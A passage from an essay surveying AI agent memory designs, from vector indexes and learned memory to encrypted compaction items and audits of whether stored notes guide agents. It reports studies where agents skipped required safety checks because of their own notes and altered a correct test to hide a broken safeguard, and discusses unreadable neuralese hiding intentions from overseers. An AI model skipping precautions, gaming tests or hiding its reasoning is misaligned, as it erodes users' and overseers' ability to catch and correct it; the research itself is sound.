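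Critics of vector stores can add that two states of an index are hard to compare by eye. In a text file, a change from €50 to €500 alters one line. In an index, it slightly changes hundreds of numbers. Two indexes can also differ when they hold the same memories, so a difference does not show that anyone changed a memory. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (2025) lists random choices in how HNSW and other indexes are built. The order in which software adds the entries matters too. In a test reported in *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* (2026), an HNSW index built in file order needed about 1.4 times as many comparisons as one built in random order to reach the same accuracy.

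Supporters of databases can reply that the manager can compare the text and fields of the entries on two dates, rather than their vectors, and use a query log to see what the agent retrieved. Li and Shi-Nash's design separates retrieval into stages partly for this purpose. To explain the €300 refund, the manager would check whether the correct rule was ever in the store, whether a filter removed it, whether the vector search returned it, and whether the agent received it and ignored it. The system must have logged each stage at the time, because if she runs the same question again months later, a rebuilt index or a new embedding model may return different entries from the ones the agent saw.

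## The case for learned memory

An agent that uses a vector store still has to put the retrieved text into the prompt. If the shop's agent held its refund policy in learned memory, as numbers that the model computes with, it wouldn't need any text about refunds in the prompt when a customer asked for money back. Supporters of learned memory argue that text loses detail, takes computation each time a model rereads it, and conveys skill poorly.

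### What text leaves out

Cai, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory Construction*, tested what happens when a model turns long conversations into notes. They joined separate conversations to imitate a long, mixed history and gave the result to the memory system Mem0. As the history grew, Mem0 kept fewer notes with less text in total, lost more of the evidence needed for later questions, and gave worse answers. Writing notes also took a lot of processing. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, four memory systems fed their models between 2 and 21 times that many tokens. Cai and colleagues' own system still uses text, but it keeps the original messages and searches them better, so their evidence counts more against rewriting conversations than against storing them in readable form.

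A stronger argument is that rereading a long text takes a lot of memory and slows the model down. A model has to hold a key-value cache for everything in its prompt, and *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 70-billion-parameter model needs 84 GB of memory for one question about a 128,000-token text. On a single high-end chip, an 8-billion-parameter model produced 77 times fewer tokens per second when its context grew from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens. Retrieval avoids much of this burden by selecting a few passages, but *Cartridges at Scale* (Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert, 2026) argues that the model must then reason from fragments.

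In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) accept that retrieval suits facts but doubt that it suits skills such as coding or reasoning, where it is hard to know which past episode to look up. An experienced shop assistant, for example, can often sense which complaint will turn into a dispute, but a note such as "watch for unhappy customers" conveys little of this skill. Training on hundreds of past complaints might convey more. However, Lin and colleagues tested only factual questions, and the island agents' text files did preserve at least one practical technique, throwing the rock hard.

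### Titans: weights that change while the model reads

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, give the rules by which this Google Research design updates its small memory network, M. For each piece of input, the model computes a key k, which works as a cue, and a value v, which is the content that M should return for that cue. The loss measures how far M is from doing so:

ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖²

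The loss is large when the input differs from what M has learned to expect. Its gradient, ∇ℓ, shows how to change each weight to reduce the error, and Behrouz and colleagues treat it as a measure of surprise. M then changes in two steps:

S_t = η_t S_{t−1} − θ_t ∇ℓ

M_t = (1 − α_t) M_{t−1} + S_t

The term θ_t sets how strongly the new input changes the memory. The term η_t carries over part of the previous change (momentum), because a surprising sentence is often followed by others that matter but are less surprising. The forgetting term α_t shrinks the old weights to make room, and ranges from 0, which keeps everything, to 1, which discards all the old contents. The model computes all three terms from the input. To recall something, it passes a query through M without changing the weights.

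With a single weight, one can follow the sums by hand. Suppose M multiplies the key by a weight of 1, the key is 1 and the value is 5. The gradient is 2 × (1 − 5) = −8. If θ is 0.1 and there is no earlier change and no forgetting, S is 0.8 and the weight rises to 1.8. The same input then arrives again, with η at 0.5 and α at 0.1:

∇ℓ = 2 × (1.8 − 5) = −6.4

S = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 6.4 = 1.04

M = 0.9 × 1.8 + 1.04 = 2.66

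The weight is moving towards 5, although forgetting holds it back a little.

In a real memory network, many weights jointly store all the pairs, so the refund limit would have no particular place or address. The right cue may retrieve the limit, but the system keeps no list of cues for a manager to go through. Two saved versions of M would differ almost everywhere even if the agent had learned only one new rule in between, because forgetting shrinks all the weights together. The weights would also be useless in another model, because its keys and values would be different.

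Behrouz and colleagues tested models of 170 to 760 million parameters and report that Titans can handle inputs of more than two million tokens. An agent's work may be split across sessions rather than contained in one long input, so a developer using Titans as agent memory would have to save M at the end of each session and load it for the next.

How much M can learn by itself is also uncertain. Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, found no public code and wrote their own small version. The model with the memory network consistently did better than attention alone. But when they froze the rest of the model and let only the memory weights change on new text, accuracy changed only in the fourth decimal place over 50 passes and then slowly declined. A full-size version might do better.

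### Cartridges: a trained key-value cache

A cartridge is a short key-value cache that takes the place of a long text. Normally a model computes a key and a value for every token at every layer. It then mixes the values, weighting each by how well its key matches the current query. Eyuboglu and colleagues train a much smaller set of keys and values directly and keep the model's weights frozen.

To produce training material, the model quizzes itself. It writes a question about one chunk of the text and answers it with the chunk in view. Training then adjusts the cartridge Z until the model predicts the same next words with Z as it did with the chunk c:

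minimise Σ D_KL( F(· | c, x) ‖ F_Z(· | x) )

Here x is the conversation so far, F gives the model's probabilities for the next token, and F_Z gives the probabilities with the cartridge loaded. D_KL measures how far F_Z departs from F, and is zero when they match. Eyuboglu and colleagues also trained a cartridge only to repeat the text. The model could then recite the text almost perfectly but answered other kinds of question badly.

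Cartridges trained with self-quizzing performed as well as the full text on average while using 38.6 times less memory. Training one for an 8-billion-parameter model took about 30 minutes on eight high-end chips, so the method is worthwhile only when many questions concern the same text. *Still* (2026) proposes compacting a cache in a single pass.

If the shop trained a cartridge on its refund policy, it could load or leave out the whole file, but the €50 limit inside would have no address of its own. Diaz (2025), in *Learned Structure in Cartridges*, suggests that the keys act as routers that different cartridges can share. If so, the keys reveal little about what any one cartridge contains. Cartridges trained on the old and new policies would differ throughout, and neither would work in a different model. If the shop keeps the policy documents, though, it can compare those and train a new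 cartridge from them, so the text is still the memory of record and the cartridge is a kind of index to it.

Even then, the cartridge may lack something in the text. Hardalov and colleagues found that the self-written questions tended to cover the prose in financial reports but not the figures in tables. If a refund policy puts its limits in a table, they could be lost too, and nobody could tell by looking at the cartridge. The questions are ordinary text, so a shop that saved them could at least check whether any covered the limits.

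Hardalov and colleagues, at Amazon, also gave each document its own cartridge. Eyuboglu and colleagues had found that pairs of separately trained cartridges worked together, but larger numbers did not. On multiple-choice questions about twenty fictional patients, accuracy was 73.6% with only the right patient's cartridge loaded and 26.0% with all twenty. The model had never learned to pick out the relevant one. When the researchers trained the cartridges with others present, accuracy was 79.0% with only the right cartridge loaded and 77.8% with all twenty.

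Other systems store internal states without training a cache for each document. Yang and colleagues describe MemoryLLM as a fixed-size pool of memory in each layer that the model itself updates. New material must therefore displace old. If each update replaced a random thirtieth of the pool, only about 36% of an item would remain after 30 updates, since (29/30)³⁰ ≈ 0.36. A successor, M+, adds a second tier in the computer's ordinary memory and a retriever trained to search it. In both systems, the refund rule would be part of a set of vectors with no label connecting them to refunds. Software could compare two copies of the pool and find which vectors had changed, but not what the change meant. Another model could not use the vectors.

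### Sparse memory fine-tuning: a million numbered slots

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, and its usual drawback is that learning new material damages old knowledge. Lin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tried to limit this damage by confining each change to a small part of the model. They replaced the usual network in one layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a pool of a million numbered slots, each with a key and a value. For every token, the model runs four lookups. Each lookup finds the 32 slots with the best-matching keys and mixes their values.

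When the model learns a fact, training changes the values in at most a few hundred slots and freezes everything else. To choose them, the method looks for slots that this lesson uses heavily and other text rarely uses:

score(i) = (c(i) / Σ c(j)) × ln((B + 1) / (b(i) + 1))

Here c(i) is the number of times the lesson used slot i, the sum is its total uses of all slots, B is the number of batches of ordinary text in a comparison set, and b(i) is the number of those batches that used slot i. Suppose B is 1,000 and the lesson used slots 1,000 times in total. A slot that the lesson used 20 times and only 9 ordinary batches used scores 0.02 × ln(1001/10) ≈ 0.09. A slot that the lesson used 50 times and every ordinary batch used scores 0.05 × ln(1) = 0, so it stays frozen. The model probably uses that slot for something general, such as grammar, that many other answers depend on.

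Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts and then measured its score on a different set of questions. The score fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning, by 71% with LoRA (a method that trains small add-on matrices), and by 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning.

This is the only one of these designs whose memory slots have usable numbers, but each fact occupies many slots. Different wordings of the same fact typically shared between 100 and 500 slots. Wordings of a fact about a swimmer's ban shared 477, although training 25 slots was enough to teach the answer. People also can't tell from a slot's number which facts depend on it.

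Comparing versions is easier than with Titans, because software can list exactly which slots changed. If the shop also logged the training text for each update, the manager could connect a group of changed slots to the supervisor's December remark. Restoring the old values might undo that lesson if no later lesson had changed the same slots. Whether this would fully remove the belief is a question about model editing. The slot values would not be usable in another model.

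In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) adapted the method for existing models. They took a 0.5-billion-parameter model, replaced the networks in three of its layers with slots, and retrained the slots on general conversations to repair the damage this caused. The altered model learned new facts with little forgetting. Their new way of choosing slots led to slightly more forgetting than the original formula on one set of facts, but more stable learning on another.

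### The objection from AI safety

In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 as a forecast, a fictional AI company lets its models pass their thoughts forward as vectors, nicknamed neuralese, instead of words. This happens in March 2027. The passage, which *an idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* reproduces, compares current models to a person with short-term memory loss who must keep writing thoughts down on paper. A model with "neuralese recurrence and memory" could remember its thoughts directly. If an agent saved these vectors for a later session, they would be learned memory.

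The scenario also gives a reason a company might want learned memory, which is that words carry little information. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* quotes the scenario's estimate that each token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 holds at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits. An internal state of 4,000 numbers, for example, with 16 bits each, can hold 64,000 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. It is unknown how much of that capacity a model could use well.

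People can't read these vectors, and *What is neuralese?* argues that overseers would therefore be unable to monitor a model's intentions and could judge it only by its behaviour. Overseers can currently read a model's written reasoning and catch some attempts to cheat on a task. The same argument applies to stored beliefs. In a text memory, a manager can find the line "Refunds under €500 need no approval" before any customer has asked for money. If the rule were stored in a vector, she might learn of it only after the agent had paid a refund.

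*Features that current AIs don't have that future AIs will have* adds a problem with testing. Discussions of AI safety usually assume a clear line between a model before release and after release. If the model keeps updating its own weights, customers are no longer using the version that the developer tested.

Memory in weights might be less dangerous than unreadable reasoning. In the comments on *13 Arguments*, one participant notes that readable reasoning is mainly useful for revealing dangerous plans, such as a plan to get around safety measures. A many-step plan would still have to appear in the written reasoning, even if the model had learned the relevant facts through its weights. This is a good reply to worries about scheming, but it doesn't help with simple mistakes. An agent that believes the false refund rule needs no plan and could approve €300 without writing anything unusual.

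### Adapters and caches as removable parts

Supporters of learned memory also reply that a developer can freeze the main model and keep the memory in a separate part, such as a cartridge or a LoRA adapter. The developer can then test the model with and without the memory, and switch that part off if something goes wrong.

Hardalov and colleagues' experiment gives this reply some support. When they loaded a random selection of patient cartridges, accuracy was 78–87% on questions about patients whose cartridge was loaded and 27–31% on questions about other patients. The model scores 37.5% on these questions with no patient records, so there was no sign that the loaded cartridges supplied answers about the other patients.

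A part that is switched on can affect answers on unrelated subjects, and how much it does so depends on its type. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested their models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge unrelated to the stored text. As they increased the size of a LoRA adapter, the score fell from 54.7% to 45.3%, while a trained cache of similar size lowered it only to 54.3%. Goyal and colleagues explain that a LoRA adapter changes how the model processes every token, whatever the subject. A shop that tested its refund adapter only on refunds could therefore miss worse answers on other subjects.

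Switching off a whole part also removes everything useful in it. If the false rule were in an adapter trained on a year of customer cases, the shop would lose everything the adapter had learned from them. Smaller parts, such as one cartridge per document, reduce this loss. Testing delays learning. The shop could train a new adapter each week and release it only after it had passed a set of refund cases, which would restore the line between before and after release, but the agent would then not learn on Tuesday from a case it had handled on Monday. The reply is weakest for Titans, where the memory changes with every input and the only clean version to return to is an earlier copy.

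In October 2026 there was little sign of learned memory in products. The published tests of Titans, cartridges and sparse memory fine-tuning used models of at most 8 billion parameters. Commercial servers do store key-value caches, but these are normally plain copies of the model's states for a given text, which the server can recompute from that text. The undated *What is neuralese?* reports no known publicly available model that passes its thoughts forward as vectors. Companies don't publish everything about their models, so the lack of public examples is weak evidence about what they use internally. In September 2026, Cai and colleagues still considered memory in weights and internal states hard to update, control and interpret, and chose text for long conversations.

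## Readable memory that users are not shown

Whether people can read an agent's memory depends on who has access to it as well as on its format. People can't read learned memory even if they have every file. Memory written in ordinary sentences can be just as unreadable to them if the provider encrypts it or shows only part of it.

### OpenAI's compaction item

Developers who build agents on OpenAI's models can have OpenAI's servers compact the context window when it fills up. The servers replace older text with a compaction item, which OpenAI's developer documentation describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable".

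A developer can set a threshold, such as 200,000 tokens. When the conversation crosses it, the server produces a compaction item, sends it to the developer in the current response, and drops older context before the model continues. To compact the conversation before the threshold, developers can add a trigger to the end of a request. They can also send the whole conversation to a separate compaction service, which returns a shorter version, as long as the original still fits in the model's window.

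The current documentation is vague about what the item replaces. It mentions "key prior state and reasoning" and adds that the separate service may also return some of the old items. An older version, which a developer quotes in the OpenAI forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, was more specific. User messages stayed word for word, and a single encrypted item replaced the model's replies, tool calls, tool results and encrypted reasoning. Under those rules, if a supervisor typed the remark about December to the shop's agent, the remark would stay readable, but the agent's conclusion that refunds under €500 need no approval would not. If the agent had found the remark in an email that it opened with a tool, the remark would become unreadable too.

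The developer's program then sends the item back with the next user message. The program may discard everything before the newest item, which OpenAI suggests to keep requests small and fast. If it does this and saves no other copy, it has no readable version of what the item replaced. If the developer lets OpenAI store the conversation, the program sends only the new message and the ID of the previous response.

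According to OpenAI's documentation, when compaction happens automatically, the item preserves the definitions of any tools that the developer added during the conversation. The documentation doesn't explain how the model selects which facts to keep, or whether a developer can get a readable copy.

It is also unclear from the page whether the decrypted item would be text. The page calls the result a "summary" elsewhere, and the developer's settings for output format apply while the model produces it, which makes sense mainly for text. But the older edition described the item as preserving the model's "latent understanding", which could refer to latent memory or just be loose wording. OpenAI could show developers a summary in words without changing how the item works, but if the item is latent memory, decrypting it wouldn't make it readable.

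Either way, the shop's manager can't search the item for "refund" or change a line in it, but she can ask the agent what it remembers. One developer in the forum thread asked about information that had gone into the item and got a fully accurate answer, but such a test covers only what a person thinks to ask about. The manager could also add a message stating the €50 limit, though the item might still contain the €500 rule. A better safeguard is to keep the original conversation as the authoritative record, correct it there and run the compaction again to replace the item.

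OpenAI presents the design as suitable for customers with zero data retention, meaning that OpenAI doesn't keep their data. The server then can't store the agent's state between requests, so the customer's program has to store it. This explains why OpenAI sends the item to the customer but not why the customer can't read it, since OpenAI could send a plain-text summary instead. A better explanation is that OpenAI is protecting the model's reasoning, which it already returned only in encrypted form. A readable item might reveal some of that reasoning.

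Developers in the thread complain that they pay for "smaller undescribed encrypted content" whose quality they can't observe. One points out that the item ties a customer to OpenAI if the customer has thrown away the original conversation. An auditor would then have no text to check the item against.

### Codex's encrypted instructions

OpenAI's coding assistant Codex can divide a job among subagents, and the main agent writes their instructions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents*, Codex has encrypted these instructions since early June 2026, and the session history shows an unreadable string where it used to show a task description. This is a clearer case than the compaction item because the instructions used to be ordinary text. If the shop used such a system and its main agent told a subagent that refunds under €500 need no approval,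 the manager could see the payment in the log but not the instruction that led to it.

For a time, developers using GPT-5.5 couldn't turn the encryption off. OpenAI then apparently made that model's instructions readable again. The larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, still required encryption, but the smallest, Luna, did not. Several developers reported that subagents failed to start work because the system couldn't decrypt their instructions.

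OpenAI had given no reason for hiding the instructions when The Decoder published its account. Some developers suspect that OpenAI wants to stop rivals from training their models on the instructions, which show how a strong model breaks down a task. The Decoder considers privacy just as plausible, because OpenAI's API already encrypts intermediate states to avoid storing them as plain text on its servers. But OpenAI could keep the instructions private on its servers without hiding them from a developer running Codex on her own computer.

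Vaughan (2026) describes a compromise that Ignat Remizov, chief technology officer of a payment service, proposed on 13 June. The subagent would still receive the encrypted instruction, but Codex would also save a readable copy of up to 8 KiB in the local history. Remizov has built a version of Codex that does this. It rejects an empty copy, but it can't directly confirm that the copy matches the instruction, because the local program can't decrypt the instruction. An auditor would still be better off with the copy than without it. According to Vaughan, OpenAI had not officially answered the proposal by 27 July, and Codex may have changed since.

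### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini show

Consumer chatbots usually give users a settings page for memory, but the page may show either the memory itself or only a description of it.

ChatGPT's memory has two versions. The older one keeps a list of saved memories, which users can edit or delete one by one. The newer one continually updates a broader picture of the user from past chats and other sources, such as files and connected email. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the memory summary on the settings page is only a high-level view, which may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for the summary, or drawn from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. ChatGPT may therefore remember something about refunds even if the summary doesn't mention them.

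Users can type corrections into the summary. They can also select "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT refer to the information less often but leaves the original source in place. ChatGPT may list sources below an answer, such as a past chat or a saved memory, though OpenAI warns that this list may be incomplete too.

The newer version appears to remember more. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user objects that the explicit list of memories was a simple way to configure ChatGPT. Users can only configure it this way if they know exactly what the list contains, and a summary can't guarantee that. OpenAI could improve what ChatGPT remembers and still show users all of it,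 so the test results don't resolve the dispute.

Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction. In an older version that a few organisations still use, Claude keeps its memory as a summary, which it updates every 24 hours. Claude now saves individual topics during a conversation. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that the settings page lists everything Claude remembers, and users can read, edit or delete each topic. Claude can also search past chats, and each search appears in the conversation with links to the chats it found.

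Employees can still lose access to this list. If an employer turns memory off, Claude stops using the saved topics but Anthropic doesn't delete them, and employees can't view or delete them in their settings until the employer turns memory back on. An employer's auditor would also have trouble checking the topics, because the people who run the account can't view an employee's individual topics in the settings, and the audit log doesn't record employees' edits. Data exports do include the topics.

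Gemini keeps a list of things the user has asked it to remember, and Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains how to edit or delete them. But Gemini can also draw on past chats and connected apps such as Gmail and Google Photos. Google tells users to remove information that came from an app by deleting every chat that contains it and disconnecting the app. These instructions don't include a way to correct a single wrong inference, even though Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* warns that users may encounter "over-personalization".

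Google has been working on a better way for users to see what Gemini remembers. Android Authority's *Gemini 'Personal snapshot' will make it a breeze to review* (2026) reported in June that a new menu option would have Gemini describe the information it has about users and let them correct it. Google's help index now lists an article on managing a memory summary. A description that Gemini writes on request could leave things out, as ChatGPT's summary does.

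| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved items | Editable list in the older version | Editable topics, presented as complete | Editable list of what the user asked it to save |
| Generated summary | Users can correct it, but it may omit details | Older version only | Google's help index lists one |
| Information from past chats | May appear as a source below an answer | Searches and links appear in the chat | Users remove it by deleting the chats |

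### An audit of a companion's memory

Even a complete list of what a memory contains at one moment doesn't show what the system has discarded, or whether a promised consolidation ever happened. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) investigated this with Lita, a companion agent they built and ran for about a month with nine colleagues. They compared Lita's descriptions of itself with the users' opinions, the code and the logs.

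Lita had separate stores for facts about each user, patterns in the user's behaviour, and a first-person account of how Lita was changing. The fact store worked, and all 253 facts survived. In the other two, each observation started with a confidence of 0.3, and a similar later observation was supposed to raise that confidence by 0.1 instead of creating a new entry.

This never happened. The program treated two entries as similar if they shared at least three words, and it identified words by the spaces between them. In English, "Refunds under €500 need no approval" and "Refunds under €500 never need approval" would easily count as similar. Lita's entries were in Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words, so the program treated each entry as one long word. After 586 writes to the two stores, every confidence score was still 0.3. The program also had code for a weekly consolidation,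 but never called it.

The fault did the most damage to Lita's memory of its heaviest users. Each user's behaviour store had room for 12 observations, and a full store was supposed to drop those with the lowest confidence scores. Because all the scores were equal, it dropped the oldest instead. The store kept 12 of 61 observations for the most talkative user and 10 of 15 for the least talkative.

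The users had little chance of noticing the fault. On average, they rated Lita's memory of past conversations at 67% of the scale, and its understanding of their interests, which relied on the faulty store, at 50%. They were more sceptical of its claim to be changing and growing through its conversations, which only one of the nine accepted. Ikeda and Ishikawa argue that users can check claims about how an agent behaves or how they themselves feel, but not claims about its internal processes. Users can notice when an agent recalls something correctly, but they can't see when it has discarded an observation.

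The write logs made the fault obvious, but being able to read the stores didn't help much in finding it. Users could list what Lita remembered about them, and one of the researchers checked a description of Lita's personality against a full copy of its self-account four months before the audit uncovered the fault.

The study had only nine users and its questionnaires were anonymous, so it can't show that a particular failure misled anyone. Ikeda and Ishikawa acknowledge that users' brief contact with Lita may explain some of the ratings. The evidence from the code and logs is much stronger, though it concerns one system with an unusual bug. Ikeda and Ishikawa recommend that developers report how many entries a memory wrote, merged and kept, and the final confidence scores. Readers could tell from these figures whether consolidation ran, but not whether it merged the right entries. When two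 people judged whether one of Lita's observations made another redundant, they agreed barely more often than expected by chance.

### The Agent Memory System Card

Mozilla and the AI research institute Mila have drafted the Agent Memory System Card, a standard form for disclosing how a memory system works. Mozilla's *Memory should be sovereign, and measurable* compares it to the model cards that developers publish to describe a model's uses and failures. The card covers how users can "inspect, edit, and permanently delete memories", control what the system remembers, and take their memories to another system. It also calls for evidence about performance and about whether information stays in the setting where it belongs. The card doesn't give a score, so readers have to weigh the answers themselves.

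The card is voluntary and still a draft, and its value will depend on how precisely companies answer. A company could answer the inspection question by describing a summary page like ChatGPT's, which would be true but of little use to an auditor unless the company also stated what the summary omits. The question about permanent deletion needs an equally precise answer, because both OpenAI and Anthropic warn that deleting a chat can leave behind a memory made from it. For OpenAI's compaction item, an honest answer would be that a developer can discard the whole item but can't read it or correct any part of it.

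## Whether a readable note shows what guides the agent

The shop's manager might read every note her agent holds, in full and in plain English, and still not learn what guides the agent, though the case for text files assumes she will. A note may misstate what happened in the session it came from. The agent may ignore a note that is in its prompt, or follow it but apply it to cases the manager would never have thought it covered. She needs a different test for each of these problems.

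### Whether the history supports the note

In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) describe DerivAudit, a method for checking stored memories against the conversations they came from. They applied it to 400 unedited memories that two memory-writing programs had produced from long conversations. Each memory came with citations to the passages that supposedly supported it.

Liu and Zhao had language models judge each memory twice, first using only the passages it cited, then using those passages plus up to 12 others that a keyword search had found in the earlier history. The text did not show which passages were cited, so any change in the verdict reflected the extra evidence. Older memories did not count as evidence, because otherwise one false memory could be used to support another.

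The judges split each memory into everything that has to be true for the whole to be true. "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" needs evidence of a move, a job and a causal link between them. With O(m) as the set of these parts, a memory m passes on evidence E only if every part does:

Y(m, E) = 1 if E supports every o in O(m), and 0 otherwise

Under this rule, "Refunds under €500 need no approval" would fail. The history contains the €500 figure, but the supervisor said only that the limit might go up, and only for December.

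| | LoCoMo conversations | HaluMem-Medium conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Memories that their citations supported | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| Memories that their citations did not sufficiently support | 42.5% | 51.0% |
| Share of those that the wider search rescued | 60.0% | 59.8% |
| Memories with support after the wider search | 79.5% | 77.0% |

More than a quarter of the memories were therefore sound but badly cited, and an auditor who checked only the citations would have rejected them. Another 17–21% still lacked support after the wider search, though the search may have missed some of the evidence.

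The unsupported memories can be hard to spot because they combine real details. In one conversation, a woman hoped to set up a sports academy and, separately, had a supportive social network. The memory described her as actively building the academy with her network's support. When Liu and Zhao asked three models to decide which memories to store, the models accepted between 59% and 90% of the unsupported ones, depending on the model and the method. Closer checking could also lead a model to reject valid memories. One model's acceptance rate for valid memories fell from 93.3% to 2.6% after the researchers added four true statements to the list of things to verify. The reference verdicts in this study also came mainly from models, but human reviewers agreed with 96% of a sample.

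An audit like this is possible only if the system has kept its sources. Ding and colleagues list preserving provenance among five conditions that an agent's stored state should always meet, but they find in their survey that researchers focus more on accumulating and retrieving such state than on governing it. In the DerivAudit results, links to sources are often incomplete, which suggests that links alone are not enough. The shop should therefore keep the full conversations as well.

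### The change-the-note test

A note can be true and still make no difference to the agent. To find out, one changes the note, holds everything else fixed and measures behaviour. For a situation o, an action a, a note m and a replacement m′, the effect of the note is:

effect = P(a | o, m) − P(a | o, m′)

For example, the manager could give fresh copies of the agent the same request for a €300 refund, 100 times with the €500 note and 100 times with the correct €50 rule. If the agent pays without approval 90 times in the first set and 15 times in the second, the €500 note raises the rate of unapproved refunds by 75 percentage points. She needs many runs because a model can respond differently to the same prompt.

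The choice of replacement matters because deleting a note also shortens the prompt and may remove a heading, either of which could affect the agent. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore used several replacements in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*. They studied agents that learn from stored experience while their weights stay fixed, using four memory systems and nine sets of tasks, including web shopping, mathematics and simulated household chores. Some of the stored experience was raw (step-by-step records of past attempts), and the rest was condensed into general lessons.

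The researchers garbled key details in the lessons, replaced the lessons with unrelated advice or meaningless symbols, or deleted everything but the headings. They also emptied the raw records, shuffled their steps, or replaced them with records of unrelated tasks.

Tampering with the raw records lowered success on most tasks, but changing the lessons usually had little effect. One of the systems, ReasoningBank, gives its agent only lessons, so raw records could not have distracted the agent from them. Removing the lessons lowered success on all four groups of web tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant advice or strings of symbols made almost no difference. The agent seems to have benefited from having a block of text there, regardless of its content.

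Zhao and colleagues suggest three reasons. First, many lessons were too vague to guide a decision. Second, the model gave more weight to its latest steps in the current task, and the lessons' estimated contribution to the output was low throughout the network. Third, the model already knew enough for some tasks. On one set of 100 questions, it scored 62 with its memory intact and 63 to 65 after every kind of tampering, including tampering with the raw records.

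Success rates are a coarse measure, because a lesson can change an agent's steps without changing whether it finishes the task. The lessons did sometimes affect the agent. Zhao and colleagues looked at tasks where the agent succeeded without lessons and failed with them. For two of the models, 61% to 87% of these failures happened because the lessons distracted the agent from the user's request.

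Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, found that notes of another kind had very large effects. Their agents did routine coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user said there was no need to keep asking, and the agent wrote itself a note about this. The researchers then put the note into a fresh session with a high-stakes simulated task, such as redirecting a large payment run. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped the necessary check in fewer than 1% of runs. With its own notes, it skipped the check in 66–81% of runs, depending on the type of task. For Claude Opus 4.7, the notes raised the rate from a similar baseline to 35–58%.

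The notes also usually influenced agents more than the raw transcripts did, the reverse of what Zhao and colleagues found. In another experiment, agents repaired outdated software tests and wrote in their notes that a failing test needs updating. They later encountered correct tests that were failing because a safeguard was broken. Claude Sonnet 5 altered such a test to hide the fault in 82% of runs with its notes, 1% with the transcripts and 3% with no memory.

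Both sets of results can be right. The lessons in Zhao and colleagues' study were advice on how to do a task, and the model could often do the task without them. The notes in Liang and colleagues' study were instructions to drop a precaution that the agent otherwise almost always took. The false refund rule also removes a precaution, so the manager should expect it to affect what the agent does.

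Liu and Zhao also tested the effect of changing a note. They put either a correct or a distorted memory in the same place in a model's prompt, and the distortion raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points. They used questions whose answers the distortion changed, so the result shows how heavily a model can rely on a note when it has little other information.

The test can miss a note's influence when another note has the same effect. Suppose the agent also holds the lesson that routine payments to customers do not need sign-off. Correcting the refund note alone might then change nothing, because the lesson is enough to make the agent pay. The manager could wrongly conclude that the refund note had never mattered. To avoid this, she has to find all the related notes and correct them together.

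### MemoSync's verdict on each memory

Few people will run their agent hundreds of times to check one note. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MemoSync*, describe a cheaper method for coding agents. After each turn, their system gives a verdict on every memory that was in the prompt:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Violated | The agent did not follow the memory |
| Shaped | The memory changed what the agent did |
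| Not applicable | Nothing in the turn called for the memory |
| No visible effect | The memory left no visible mark on the result |

The agent cites memories as it works, but it may claim to follow a rule while breaking it. MemoSync therefore audits the agent in a separate branch of the conversation, where a model rereads the whole exchange and checks it against the memories. In one example, a project's rule is that prices must be whole numbers of cents. The agent records $12.50 as 12.5 instead of 1250, and the audit marks the rule as violated and points to the line.

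"Violated" is the easiest verdict to trust because anyone can check the evidence in the output. "Shaped" is less reliable because the audit never runs the agent without the memory. A note telling the shop's agent to ask for approval could get the verdict "shaped" even if the agent would have asked anyway.

Zhang and colleagues tested the whole system with 132 people who had used AI coding assistants. Each person worked with an agent on two web applications over four sessions, which took a median of 131 minutes in total. The researchers split them into three groups of 44. One group shared Markdown files with the agent, and another had an automatic memory that they could view only as a summary. The third used MemoSync, which asked them to approve new memories and showed them which memories the agent was about to use. After each session, participants saw every stored item and rated how fully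 the agent remembered it, how well it matched what they wanted, and how much the agent had applied it.

| | Markdown files | Automatic memory | MemoSync |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy about what the agent had stored | 76.2% | 87.1% | 93.6% |
| Match between stored and wanted content | 66.2% | 77.6% | 88.0% |
| Gap between perceived and actual use, on a five-point scale | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Task score | 51.1% | 47.7% | 59.8% |

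These results count against the case for text files, because the people who could open and edit the complete memory knew its contents least well. Zhang and colleagues think these people lost track as the files grew. Text-file users also seldom checked the memory, doing so about 9 times per person over the four sessions, compared with 70 for MemoSync users. This gives some support to Zep's claim that people rarely review agents' files in practice. The extra checking in MemoSync did not make the work feel harder, apparently because the system showed people memories when they mattered.

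Every item on the questionnaire was in the agent's memory, so the right answer was always the top rating, and a trusting person could get a high accuracy score without checking anything. The study also can't show how much the verdicts contributed, because MemoSync differed from the other systems in many other ways.

In all three groups, the finished code scored about 90% or more for carrying out the memories that people wanted the agent to have. So the agent mostly followed its notes on ordinary project rules, whichever kind of readable notes it had.

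### How far the agent takes a note to apply

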